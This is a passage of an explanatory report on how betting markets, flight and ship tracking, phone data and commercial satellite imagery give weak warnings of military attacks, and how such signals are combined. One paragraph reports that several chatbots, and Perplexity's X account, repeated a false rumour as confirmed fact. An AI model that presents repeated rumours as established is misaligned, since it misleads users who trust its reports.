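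A government that had acted on a betting price would have good reasons to keep quiet about it, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no government has done so. It would also be hard to separate the effect of the odds from that of other signals. Before the February strikes on Iran, analysts were already following carrier movements and satellite images, and journalists were quoting inside sources, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Any precautions Iran took that night could have been a response to those signals.

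Parameter, a cryptocurrency news site, mentions reports that people consulted Polymarket during Iranian strikes when deciding whether to go to a shelter. It does not say who they were or how many did so. If the reports are true, this was dangerous, because prices were often low the day before an attack.

Intelligence agencies could avoid some problems of public markets by running their own, but the Lowy Institute sees two difficulties. Agencies share secrets only with people who need them, which is hard to do in a market open to many analysts. They also could not reasonably let staff bet real money, although markets on subjects other than sport tend to be more accurate when traders use cash.

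## Tracking aircraft, ships and phones

Flight and ship tracks record part of the preparation for an attack, whereas betting prices reflect what traders believe about it. Hobbyists followed American aircraft for days or weeks before the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026 and the raid on Venezuela in January 2026. Each time they saw large forces gathering, but the tracks did not show when the attack would begin.

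### How receivers locate aircraft and ships

An aircraft with ADS-B gets its position from GPS satellites, and its transponder broadcasts that position by radio, along with the aircraft's identity, altitude and speed. The signal is unencrypted, so anyone in range can read it. Sites such as Flightradar24 and ADS-B Exchange combine the signals from receivers around the world, many of them in hobbyists' homes. The OpenSky Network does the same for researchers. It had more than 2,500 registered receivers in January 2020, according to *Classi-Fly* (2019). *OpenSky Report 2025* (2025) puts its archive at more than 40 trillion transponder replies.

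Some aircraft transmit an identity code but no position. Software can still locate them by multilateration, which compares the times at which several receivers pick up the same signal:

difference in distance = difference in arrival time × speed of light

Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If a signal reaches receiver B 100 microseconds after receiver A, the aircraft is 30 kilometres farther from B than from A. On a map, all the points that fit this difference form a curve. A third receiver adds a second curve, and if the altitude is known, the aircraft is where the two curves cross. Flightradar24's *How We Track Flights with MLAT* reports that the site has needed three receivers instead of four since January 2025. The calculated positions are generally accurate to within 10–100 metres.

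The receivers' clocks must agree closely, because an error of one millisecond shifts the calculated distance by about 300 kilometres. ADS-B Exchange's *Flight Tracking Tech* explains that the software corrects the clocks using nearby aircraft that do broadcast their positions. The positions of the aircraft and receivers are known, so the software can calculate how long the signal should have taken to reach each receiver.

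Coverage is patchy because receivers need a clear line of sight. Over most of Europe and North America, Flightradar24's multilateration works only above about 5,000–10,000 feet, and the open ocean has almost no receivers. Flight-tracking sites also differ in what they show, partly because some hide certain aircraft on request. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, found the flight history of a US Coast Guard search plane on ADS-B Exchange but not on Flightradar24.

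Ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through AIS to nearby vessels, coastal stations and satellites. International rules require it on passenger ships and on ships above 300 gross tonnage that make international voyages, according to *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026). Crews enter the ship's name and type by hand, and *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) calls these entries unreliable in practice.

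The AIS requirement exempts warships, and military aircrews can switch off ADS-B, so the public sees mostly the military movements that commanders are willing to show. Flightradar24's *Following the fuel* says that military aircraft appear on its map because their operators want them to.

### Why tankers give more away than bombers

A long-range bomber can fly from its home base to the target and back without transmitting, but its tankers have to be in position along the route first. ItaMilRadar's *US Tanker Squadron Departs Qatar as Iran Tensions Rise* (2026) describes tankers as among the first aircraft to move when planners expect to need sustained air operations. A large bombing operation needs more than 25 tankers, according to a RAND study cited by The National (2025), and that many are hard to hide in airspace shared with airliners.

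Transport flights suggest that a force is building up supplies, although the tracks don't show what the planes are carrying. Surveillance aircraft circle or fly back and forth for hours, which shows roughly where they are looking. On 9 February 2026, an American patrol plane was flying back and forth over the Persian Gulf while a British surveillance aircraft was over the Black Sea. Airforce Technology noted that such patrols are frequent and don't reliably indicate a coming operation.

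Analysts can also read too much into whether a transponder is on. On 14 January 2026, several tanker aircraft left Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar, and switched off their transponders. ItaMilRadar took this as a sign of a sensitive operation, though the strikes on Iran came more than six weeks later. During a ceasefire that April, the fact-checking site Misbar (2026) noticed American crews leaving their transponders on and interpreted this as a possible deterrent signal. Either interpretation may be right, but if analysts count both silence and visibility as signs of preparation, they can't use transponder status to tell whether an operation is coming.

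### The strike on Iran in June 2025

The Aviationist (2025) reported that about 30 American tankers crossed the Atlantic on the night of 15–16 June, departing with ADS-B on. TWZ (2025), a defence news site, called such a large simultaneous movement very peculiar but could not establish its purpose. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi's *US is Sending Tanker Aircrafts to Europe* (2025) linked the flights to Atlantic Trident 25, an exercise that began in Finland that day. This was a reasonable guess, although an exercise with just over 40 aircraft of all kinds would hardly need 30 extra tankers.

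Early on 21 June, eight tankers flew from Oklahoma towards the base of the B-2 stealth bombers in Missouri and then turned west. The leading tanker, which was part of a diversion, became the most tracked flight in the world. Seven B-2s were flying east with dozens of other tankers, and none of them appeared on Flightradar24 on the way to Iran. The first trace of the eastbound force came at about 03:35 UTC on 22 June, roughly four and a half hours after the last bombs fell, when tankers over the Mediterranean turned for home.

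People tracking the tankers could therefore tell nearly a week in advance that the United States was preparing for something. On the last day, they could also correctly guess that B-2s were involved, but they would have looked for the bombers in the wrong direction.

### The raid on Venezuela in January 2026

The American build-up in the Caribbean was public for months before US forces captured Nicolás Maduro. In the last few days before the raid, trackers also saw F-22 fighters and B-1 bombers fly south from their home bases. Even after the raid, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Airpower Paved the Way for Delta Force to Capture Venezuela’s Maduro* left open whether those flights had been rehearsals, decoys or the start of operations that were later called off.

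More than 150 aircraft from 20 locations took part in the raid, yet The Aviationist (2026) found very little activity on flight-tracking sites that night, unlike on many of the preceding days. The presence of F-22s in the region was only a rumour until someone photographed 12 of them in Puerto Rico afterwards.

The raid took place on the first Saturday of January, and military traffic normally drops at weekends and holidays. The sudden quiet could therefore have been a normal lull, although in principle it could also have been a warning.

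### The strikes on Iran in February 2026

Volunteers had counted about 20 tankers at Al Udeid by 31 January, according to UK Defence Journal. A week later, a report claimed that as many as 112 C-17 transport aircraft had entered the region. Airforce Technology checked Flightradar24 but could not confirm the number. It did find five C-17s at Al Udeid and 12, more than usual, at Ramstein, a large American base in Germany.

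*Final Pieces Moving Into Place For Potential Attack On Iran* (Altman, 2026) reported on 17 February that at least 12 F-22s, 36 F-16s, two radar planes and a U-2 spy plane were heading east. Another 18 stealth fighters had left England for Jordan the day before. On 26 February, two days before the attack, The Aviationist (2026) relayed a spotter's report that tankers were bringing 24 more fighters to England.

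Analysts interpreted this force differently:

| | Altman, 17 February | CSIS, 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| Forces considered | American and Israeli | American |
| Length of a possible campaign | Weeks | Not several weeks |
| American attack on Iran's leaders | No forecast | Unlikely |

The second column comes from *U.S. Military in the Middle East* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 28 February American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and carried out nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). The war lasted about a month. CSIS may have gone wrong partly because it left out Israel's air force and more American aircraft were still arriving. Its analysts are defence specialists with good public data, so their mistake shows how hard it is to infer a plan from a list of aircraft.

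### Why a build-up doesn't reveal a decision

On 20 February Matthew Savill, a military analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, asked, "what is all this buildup for?" (RUSI, *Iran deal prospects will be clear within 10 days, Trump says*, 2026). The same aircraft could have supported an attack, protected allies or put pressure on Iran in the negotiations then under way. Three days before the June 2025 strike, the White House said Trump would decide within two weeks.

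Flight tracks are as poor a guide to timing as betting prices, and the Venezuelan raid is the clearest example. The force was ready by Christmas Day, but strikes in Nigeria took priority. Commanders received Trump's final approval at 03:46 UTC on 3 January, and the helicopter assault on Caracas began at 06:01. Before the approval, even a perfect record of every aircraft's position would have shown only that a raid was possible.

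Past attacks can also make ordinary movements look like warnings. On 18 January 2026, Misbar (2026) compared tanker flights to Hawaii with the movements before the June 2025 strike, but the next attack came almost six weeks later. Airlines avoid a country when they fear an attack, even if nobody has ordered one. In May, Gulf News' *Near-empty air traffic and navigation 'spoofing' stoke fears of fresh strikes* reported that observers found the near-empty skies over Iran eerily similar to those before the February strikes, though Trump had just said he had called off new attacks.

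### Recognising aircraft by how they fly

Software can search many more tracks than a group of volunteers. In 2017 BuzzFeed News used it to find surveillance planes whose operators had hidden their identity, for example by registering them to fictitious companies. Columbia Journalism Review's *How BuzzFeed News revealed hidden spy planes in US airspace* (2017) explains the method:

1. The journalists took four months of flight data on almost 20,000 aircraft and calculated each one's turning rates, speeds, altitudes, flight times and the area it covered.
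2. They trained a program on almost 100 known planes of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and on 500 randomly chosen aircraft. The program was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees.
3. The program then gave every aircraft a probability of being a surveillance plane. Turning rates mattered most, because such planes fly in tight circles.

The search found a US Marshals plane that had hunted drug cartel leaders in Mexico, as well as aircraft belonging to the military and its contractors. Some Air Force special operations planes transmitted codes from old civilian registrations, so one appeared in the data as a powered parachute, but its flight pattern still gave it away. The program also flagged skydiving planes, which circle over small areas too.

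This method works best for activities that leave a distinctive, repeated pattern. A reporter can spend months checking each candidate, while someone trying to warn of an attack may have only hours. There are also far fewer examples of aircraft preparing for a secret strike than of planes circling over cities.

Anomaly-detection software, which can also flag unusual trading, does not need such examples. It predicts an aircraft's next movements and raises an alarm when the real track differs too much. Models such as *FlowATC* (2026), which predicts flight paths around San Francisco Bay, could make these predictions. But most of FlowATC's training data comes from airliners and light aircraft, so a military flight might look unusual simply because it is military. A storm or a closed runway can also send an airliner on an unusual path.

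A similar problem arises in classifying ships. For *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks*, Nielsen (2025) collected 1,910 tracks from the Baltic. Only 28 belonged to military vessels, too few for the software to learn from, so Nielsen left them out of the training data.

### Finding ships that go silent

A ship that stops broadcasting may be hiding, but it may also be out of range or have a broken transmitter. One way to look for suspicious gaps is to compare each ship with its own habits, as in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026). The rule has a minimum gap, so that it ignores short interruptions:

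alarm threshold = the larger of the minimum gap and (multiplier × the ship's median gap)

With a minimum of 10 minutes and a multiplier of 5, a ship that normally reports every three minutes would trigger an alarm after 15 minutes of silence. A single silent ship may have faulty equipment, but if several nearby ships go silent together, someone may be jamming GPS.

Neither pattern proves that a crew switched off the transmitter. *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (2023) reported that no known dataset labelled deliberate shutdowns separately from ordinary lost signals. Without such labels, researchers cannot properly measure how often an alarm is right.

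Satellites can find a ship that isn't broadcasting on AIS by detecting its hull with radar or picking up its other radio emissions. Those emissions don't reveal the ship's name, so software compares each radio detection with the AIS tracks of nearby ships. A detection that matches none of them may come from a ship that isn't broadcasting on AIS.

*Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to match radio detections to the AIS tracks of cargo ships off the United States. When several ships were possible matches, the best statistical model chose the right one 86% of the time. A simple rule based on the nearest track in space and time did better, at 90%. It also rated a silent ship as more suspicious than a broadcasting one in about 90% of comparisons. Performance would probably be worse in real use, because the team simulated the radio detections and removed ships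 with irregular tracks.

In *Sea-Scan*, Tian, Raj and colleagues (2026) used a 120-kilometre fibre-optic cable between Wales and Dublin to detect ships. A passing ship's noise slightly strains the fibre, which changes the light inside it. The system detected 444 of 454 ship crossings and gave false alarms in 9 of 454 recordings without a known ship, or about 2%. In that test, where half the recordings contained a ship, 98% of its alarms were correct. If only one recording in 100 contained a ship, about one alarm in three would be correct.

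Tian and colleagues also ran the system on all 4,343 recordings in which AIS showed no ship nearby, and it flagged 42. A 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 87 alarms, so the count alone is not evidence of hidden ships. The researchers checked the 42 recordings and found tones typical of ships, which is better evidence. Some of the sources may have been small boats that don't have to carry AIS. Cable recordings aren't an open signal unless the operator shares or sells them.

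Finding silent ships doesn't necessarily give warning of an attack. *48 Hours Into the Iran War*, by the maritime data company Windward, describes a rise of more than 200% in activity by silent ships during the first night of the February 2026 conflict. The first strikes had fallen that morning, so the rise was probably a reaction to the war.

### Phones in a traffic jam and on a running route

Google Maps estimates traffic from the locations of Android phones. *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war* (White, 2022) describes how this data helped researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California see Russia's invasion of Ukraine begin early on 24 February 2022. The day before, a student had found a Russian armoured unit in a satellite radar image, lined up beside a highway near Belgorod as if ready to leave. Another student then checked Google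 Maps and saw a traffic jam at exactly that spot at about 3 a.m. local time. Jeffrey Lewis, who led the group, tweeted that someone was "on the move".

White, who was in the room, remembers Vladimir Putin announcing the operation about an hour later. Vice's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* put the announcement hours before the tweet, but Carscoops also reported that Lewis posted before the invasion started. The traffic data therefore gave a short warning.

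The inference worked because the researchers already expected an invasion and knew which road to watch. The phones may have belonged to civilians stuck behind the column, so the jam could have appeared in the data even if the soldiers had left their own phones at home. Without the radar image, the jam would have looked much like one caused by an accident or roadworks, and a program watching every road in the region would have found many of those.

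Fitness apps have also exposed military bases. In November 2017 Strava, an app that records runs and cycle rides, published a world map of its users' combined routes. Two months later Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that the map showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan. Few local people used the app, so the routes of soldiers jogging around a base stood out on the mostly dark map. The map combined routes recorded over a long period, so it could show where troops were stationed but not when they were about to move.

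## Satellite images read by recognition software

A satellite can photograph a parked aircraft even when its transponder is off, so images can fill some of the gaps in flight and ship tracks. Governments once held nearly all such images. Now anyone with a laptop and a credit card can order one of nearly any place on Earth, the aerospace researcher Michael Dahm says in *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026). Software can also do much of the image analysis that once required large teams of skilled analysts, according to the aviation site FlightGlobal.

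The most disputed example is MizarVision, a Chinese company that published labelled pictures of American bases before and during the 2026 war with Iran. The pictures clearly showed forces gathering, but it is much less certain whether they helped Iran aim its missiles.

### From order to alert

Producing an alert from a satellite image usually takes six steps:

1. A customer orders a picture of a particular place, and the operator schedules a satellite to take it. Operators call this tasking.
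2. The satellite photographs the place as it passes.
3. It sends the data to a ground station, where computers correct distortions and line the picture up with a map.
4. Detection software draws a box around each object it recognises and names it, for example as a tanker or a fighter.
5. A program compares the result with earlier pictures of the same place and raises an alarm if the difference is large.
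6. An analyst checks the picture before anyone acts on it.

The detector is usually a neural network trained on many pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. It gives each box a score between 0 and 1, and the program keeps only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false detections but misses more real aircraft.

What the software can recognise depends first on resolution, which is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), a Financial Times investigation, puts the resolution of Iran's Noor-3 military satellite at about 5 metres and that of the Chinese-built TEE-01B at about half a metre. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, pictures that identify equipment on bases typically have a resolution of about 0.3 metres and come from the American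 company Vantor. Searches for ships use wider, coarser pictures, such as those from Europe's Sentinel satellites. An F-22 fighter is about 19 metres long and the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford about 337 metres, so they cover very different numbers of pixels:

| Resolution | Example | Pixels along an F-22 | Pixels along the carrier |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.3 m | Vantor | 63 | 1,123 |
| 0.5 m | TEE-01B | 38 | 674 |
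| 5 m | Noor-3 | 4 | 67 |
| 10 m | Sentinel | 2 | 34 |

Four pixels may be enough to show that something is on the tarmac, but not to identify it. An aircraft carrier is still easy to see at 10-metre resolution.

Timing depends on revisit time, which is the interval between two satellite images of the same place, and on the delay between taking a picture and delivering it. If the visits are evenly spaced, a change on the ground will on average reach the customer after:

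average wait = revisit time ÷ 2 + delay

Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that Vantor's ten satellites can return to a high-priority place 15 times a day and deliver a picture in as little as 15 minutes. At one visit every 96 minutes, the average wait would be 48 minutes for a satellite to pass plus 15 for delivery, or 63 minutes before anyone has analysed the picture. Planet Labs, another American company, photographs much of the Earth with about 200 satellites, but only once a day, so the average wait would be 12 hours plus delivery time.

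These figures are for optical satellites, which work like ordinary cameras and need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they also work at night and through cloud. Radar is good at finding metal ships on open water, or vehicles beside a road, such as the Russian column that the Middlebury student spotted near Belgorod. But radar images are grainy and have no natural colour, and the same aircraft can look quite different from another angle, so aircraft types are harder to tell apart.

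The January 2026 raid on Caracas began two and a quarter hours after commanders received Trump's final approval. That is longer than the average wait for a satellite picture under the best conditions, but it was the middle of the night, so an optical satellite would have been almost useless. A radar satellite might have detected aircraft leaving if someone had pointed it at the right few of the 20 locations they flew from, but analysts would still have had to know that this was not another rehearsal.

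### How far to trust the labels

Recall and precision can describe a detector as well as a system that warns of attacks. For a detector, recall is the share of real aircraft it labels, and precision is the share of its labels that are correct. Both can be much lower for naming aircraft than for finding them, because the software may draw a box in the right place and give the aircraft the wrong name.

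MizarVision's reputation for accuracy rests on impressive pictures rather than on measurements of this kind. Duveiller (2026), in *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous*, a study for the French institute IFRI, calls the quality and precision of its analyses surprising but cites no test that measured their errors. The Wall Street Journal said in a report in the Greek newspaper To Vima that it could not independently verify the company's claims. At least one claim looks plausible. MizarVision counted 11 F-22s at an Israeli base on 27 February, ten days after Altman reported at least 12 heading east.

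Labels are less reliable when cloud, haze or long shadows hide outlines, and a hangar hides the whole aircraft. Rare types are also harder to label because they appear in few training pictures, the same problem that led Nielsen to leave military ships out of a classifier. Some types look very similar, such as the E-3 radar plane and the KC-135 tanker, which are both four-engined Boeings of about the same size. The most obvious difference is a radar disc about 9 metres wide on the E-3's back, which is about 18 pixels across at half-metre resolution but only two at 5 metres. Armies also use decoys and painted silhouettes to fool the software.

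Even a good detector can produce misleading comparisons. Suppose that 40 aircraft are parked at a base and the software finds each with a probability of 95%. If its misses are independent and it never sees an aircraft that isn't there, the standard deviation of the count is:

√(40 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 1.4

The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so an apparent departure of two aircraft could easily be a software error. Automatic counting can detect a large build-up, such as the arrival of 20 aircraft, but an analyst still has to look at the pictures to tell whether two bombers have left.

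### MizarVision's pictures of American bases

MizarVision, which has no satellites of its own, runs recognition software on other companies' images and combines the results with ADS-B and AIS tracks. According to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*, MizarVision's first large set of pictures reportedly appeared on 20 February 2026, eight days before the war. They showed American aircraft moving to Ovda, an air base in southern Israel, as well as fighters in Saudi Arabia and Qatar and ships in the Arabian Sea.

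FlightGlobal dates the company's first post on X to 24 February. The two dates are compatible because MizarVision also posted on the Chinese social network Weibo, where it had been tracking American carriers since at least 2025.

More pictures followed almost every day. On 24 February the company marked the Patriot air defence systems at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Two days later it showed the carrier Gerald R. Ford, which had left Crete, and fighters, tankers and transport planes on the island of Diego Garcia. On 27 February it reported seven F-22s parked at Ovda and four more on the runway. The United States and Israel attacked Iran about 24 hours later.

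The company also combined open signals. It used flight-tracking software to follow a Navy patrol plane from Bahrain to the part of the Arabian Sea where the carrier Abraham Lincoln was operating, and suggested that the plane was protecting the ship. By 1 March its pictures also covered bases in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

The business site Bizz Buzz reports that MizarVision claims to have catalogued roughly 2,500 American military assets across the region, including fighters and missile defence systems. This number is hard to interpret because it doesn't appear in the more detailed accounts by FlightGlobal or by Zwartz and Calderwood, and it could include the same aircraft several times if the company added up labels from successive pictures.

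Reports also disagree about the company's name and location. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, a US Treasury database, lists it as Meentropy Technology (Hangzhou) Co. Ltd, with MizarVision as an alias and an address in Hangzhou. "Mi Entropy", which appears in a congressional letter, is another rendering of the same Chinese name. FlightGlobal and NDTV place the company in Shanghai, probably because it first registered there. The registration code in the Treasury's entry contains 310115, the number for Shanghai's Pudong district. Hangzhou is more likely to be its current location.

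### Where the pictures came from

The origin of the pictures affects how recent they were and who could have stopped the supply. MizarVision told the South China Morning Post that it used both Western and Chinese commercial sources, but it would not identify the source of any particular picture.

Hu Bo, who directs a maritime research centre at Peking University, told Pekingnology he was "100% sure" that the February pictures came from American and European satellites. He also thought their resolution matched that of Western satellites. The method is sound because the angle of view and the time of a picture show roughly where the satellite was, and analysts can compare that position with published orbits.

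Two American companies, Planet and Vantor, deny supplying the pictures. According to *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Planet spokesperson said that MizarVision is not a client and that Planet had verified that the wartime pictures did not come from its satellites. Vantor said that it sells no images to Chinese entities. The pictures could still have come from a Western source, since a customer can pass on pictures and there are other suppliers.

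In April the House Select Committee on China (2026) told the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the likely source was Airbus. The committee had worked with a satellite expert to simulate the paths of four Airbus satellites over 48 hours around the time of a picture of Prince Sultan air base. They counted a moment as a possible match if a satellite was in the right position, could point its camera at the base and had enough daylight. They found two daily windows of about ten hours each.

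This shows only that Airbus satellites could have taken the picture. The windows are so long that they exclude very little of the day, and the simulation did not test any other company's satellites. The committee excluded Chinese satellites partly because it thought they could not produce such sharp images, but TEE-01B is Chinese-built and has a resolution of about half a metre. Airbus said that the letter contained many inaccuracies and that the company complies with sanctions and export controls.

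On 13 March, MizarVision celebrated Chinese satellites photographing F-22s at an Israeli base "for the first time". If that picture was new, the one from February probably did not come from a Chinese satellite. Ryan Fedasiuk, who also commented on the pizza index, understands that MizarVision buys many images taken by China's Jilin satellites. The evidence best fits a mixture of suppliers, with Western satellites the more likely source of the February pictures.

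Someone in China's private defence industry who knows the company's platform told the Washington Post that it analyses publicly available Western images but has no real-time access to American ones. A picture posted on 27 February may therefore have been hours or days old. Pekingnology (2026) later argued that the company had used the mystery about its sources as marketing, letting people imagine that it could collect intelligence itself. Marketing is a more ordinary explanation for the posts than a signal from Beijing, although Dahm suspects that someone in the Chinese state may have paid for the pictures that the company released for free.

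### Seeing the build-up but not the hour

Satellite images are good evidence of a build-up. Flight trackers had seen F-22s heading east, and a satellite image then showed 11 of them on the ground in Israel. In late 2021 and early 2022, the United States published commercial images of Russian troops around Ukraine to persuade European leaders that Russia was preparing to invade.

The picture from Ovda looks like a precise warning only because the war began a day later. MizarVision published pictures of Prince Sultan at least half a dozen times in the week before the war, and of other places on several of the same days, so an attack on almost any day that week would have closely followed one of its posts. The 27 February post described the aircraft and a stream of supply flights but didn't forecast an attack. Someone who saw four F-22s on the runway might reasonably have expected them to go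 to war that day, which was a day too early.

MizarVision also says it tracked the American build-up around Venezuela "months in advance" of the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, which may well be true, since the build-up was public. But Beijing still appeared surprised by the raid, so any Chinese officials who relied on such images evidently didn't learn the date from them. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects that the publicity about Iran was partly an attempt to make up for being caught off guard in Venezuela.

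More frequent images would help only up to a point. Chinese state media say that the Jilin satellites can visit a place up to 40 times a day, or about every 36 minutes. At that rate an observer could see bombers leaving a base while they were still hours from a distant target. But the observer would also see every exercise, patrol and ferry flight, and would have to decide which departure was not routine.

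### Whether Iran used the pictures to aim

Accurate aiming requires coordinates, which a sharp satellite image can supply. Zwartz and Calderwood reported for ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, that the Pentagon believed Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using MizarVision's pictures to help choose targets. Their source worked in the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and a second American official, based in Australia, confirmed that this was the classified assessment.

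The DIA source's reason for the conclusion was that Iran had hit specific equipment identified in the pictures, as well as the bases where it was. Iranian forces attacked Prince Sultan less than 48 hours after the 27 February post, fatally wounding an American service member. On 27 March they hit an E-3 and several KC-135s there, and the House committee notes that MizarVision had labelled both types of aircraft.

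That match is weak evidence that Iran used the pictures. MizarVision had labelled aircraft, radars and air defences at most of the large American bases in the region, so Iran could hardly have attacked one without hitting something labelled. Radar planes and tankers are also obvious targets for any military that wants to weaken an air campaign. A hit on a labelled aircraft was therefore likely whether or not Iran had looked at the pictures, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. The DIA may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages, but the source didn't describe any.

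Other accounts are more cautious. FlightGlobal thought it unclear whether Iran had used the pictures, and NDTV found no confirmed evidence that it had. Duveiller regards Iran's use of satellite images as established but MizarVision only as a possible contributor. Even so, other outlets made the claim stronger as they repeated it. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) cited "officials" where there had been a single DIA source, and stated as fact that Iran had used the pictures. When Washington imposed sanctions in May, the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* listed MizarVision among companies that had given Iran arms-related assistance, but the specific conduct it described was publishing open-source images of American military activity.

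The evidence about TEE-01B is much stronger, because dated logs are far more specific than a resemblance between published pictures and later targets. According to leaked Iranian documents seen by the Financial Times, the Revolutionary Guard agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of the satellite. Logs show that it photographed Prince Sultan on 13, 14 and 15 March. On 14 March, Trump confirmed that Iran had hit American planes there. A military needs pictures from before a strike to choose targets and from after it to check the damage. Beijing dismissed the report as untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports* (2026).

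Iran probably had other sources too:

- The Russian-built Khayyam satellite has a resolution of 0.7 to 1 metre, according to The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*.
- A Ukrainian intelligence assessment says that Russian satellites surveyed sites in 11 countries and that Moscow shared the images with Iran, as Ynetnews' *Russian satellites helped Iran target US and regional sites* (2026) reports.
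- Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told the Financial Times that Iran also has people watching American bases in the region.

CNN later found that 14 Russian spy satellites had passed over an American base in Saudi Arabia two days before a major attack in March, according to The Yeshiva World's *CNN Reveals*. Like the Airbus simulation, this shows that satellites could have taken pictures, but not what they photographed or who received the results.

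MizarVision's labels can have added very little information about buildings. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (2026), a Bellingcat investigation, Vandermeersch found that Google Maps labelled the main headquarters and a gym at Camp Buehring in Kuwait, both of which Iranian strikes destroyed. Reviews indicated when the gym was busiest. Vandermeersch confirmed the location of the headquarters from a photograph the US military had published. Experts told Bellingcat that such information could have helped Iran, but that Iran would also have had other intelligence.

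The pictures could have been more useful for locating aircraft and Patriot launchers, which move. TEE-01B was a single satellite covering sites from Jordan to Djibouti, so free pictures from MizarVision could have filled gaps between its passes. The labels might also have saved Iranian analysts time. But a picture of a parked aircraft soon goes out of date. Asked about adversaries sharing intelligence with Iran, Hegseth said that "ultimately we move things around".

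MizarVision could therefore plausibly have given Iran some help with moving targets, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did. A stronger case would need records comparable to the TEE-01B logs, such as an Iranian target list with coordinates or labels copied from one of the company's posts.

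## Combining weak signals into one forecast

Tanker flights, betting prices and satellite images are each weak warnings of an attack, but together they can form a strong one. The combined warning is stronger when the signals come from separate observations than when they repeat the same one.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Each independent signal multiplies the odds of an operation by its likelihood ratio:

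odds after all signals = odds before × ratio A × ratio B × ratio C

Suppose that the alarm in the earlier hypothetical example, with its likelihood ratio of 16, comes from tanker flights. In the same week the betting price of an attack jumps, which has a ratio of 5, and news reports about a possible attack multiply, which has a ratio of 3. An operation starts in 2% of weeks, so the odds begin at 2 to 98:

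| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of an operation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None yet | – | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| Tanker flights | 16 | 32 to 98 | 25% |
| Betting price | 5 | 160 to 98 | 62% |
| News reports | 3 | 480 to 98 | 83% |

The absence of a signal is also evidence. Suppose that the betting price jumps in 70% of the weeks before an operation and in 14% of other weeks. The market is then quiet in 30% of the weeks before an operation and in 86% of other weeks, so a quiet market has a likelihood ratio of 30 ÷ 86, or about 0.35. If tanker flights alone put the chance of an operation at 25%, a quiet market lowers it to about 10%. Anyone who adds up alarms and ignores quiet signals will overestimate the chance of an operation.

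### Signals that repeat one another

The 83% is correct only if the signals are independent, and they may not be, because bettors can watch tanker flights too. Suppose the betting price jumps in 85% of weeks with a tanker alarm and 10% of weeks without one, whether or not an operation is coming. The price will still jump in 70% of weeks before an operation and about 14% of other weeks, but only because tanker alarms are more common before operations. Someone who studied the betting alone would measure a likelihood ratio of 5.

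But once the tanker alarm has sounded, the price is just as likely to jump when no operation is coming, so the jump adds no information. If the news reports are also about the tankers, the chance of an operation stays near 25%. The rule for signals that may overlap is:

combined ratio = ratio for tankers × ratio for betting in weeks with the same tanker signal

In practice, signals often overlap only partly. If the betting price jumped in 90% of the tanker-alarm weeks that preceded an operation and in 60% of the other tanker-alarm weeks, the extra ratio would be 1.5 and the chance of an operation would be 33%. Software can track this overlap with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which things influence which. An analyst can draw an arrow from the tankers to the betting price so that the program doesn't count the tankers twice. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian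 Networks* (2026) applies the technique to political events.

Double counting is the main fault of dashboards and automated summaries. World Monitor, a free website, displays more than 450 data sources, including webcams, GPS jamming and headlines chosen by AI, according to Oman Observer's *AI war dashboards give users a God's eye view* (2026). Some dashboards also carry live betting feeds. A visitor could see tankers on the map, a headline about the tankers and a betting price that rose because of the headline, and count them as three independent pieces of evidence.

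Chatbots make the same mistake with rumours, treating many reports that repeat one claim as more than one piece of evidence. In June 2025 a false claim spread that Flightradar24 data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six days after the first such claim appeared, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. The X account of Perplexity, an AI search company, posted that "multiple credible reports" confirmed it.

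### What forecasting agents do

Language models can now do much of an open-source analyst's routine work, such as searching for reports, translating them, suggesting where a photograph was taken and comparing conflicting accounts. A forecasting agent uses these abilities to estimate the probability of an event.

Cassi AI's system ranked first in July 2026 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting skill. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries and keeps relevant, recent pages. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. *ForecastAgentSearch* (2026) proposes a similar system for geopolitics that selects specialised agents for each question and gives them event histories,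 news and images.

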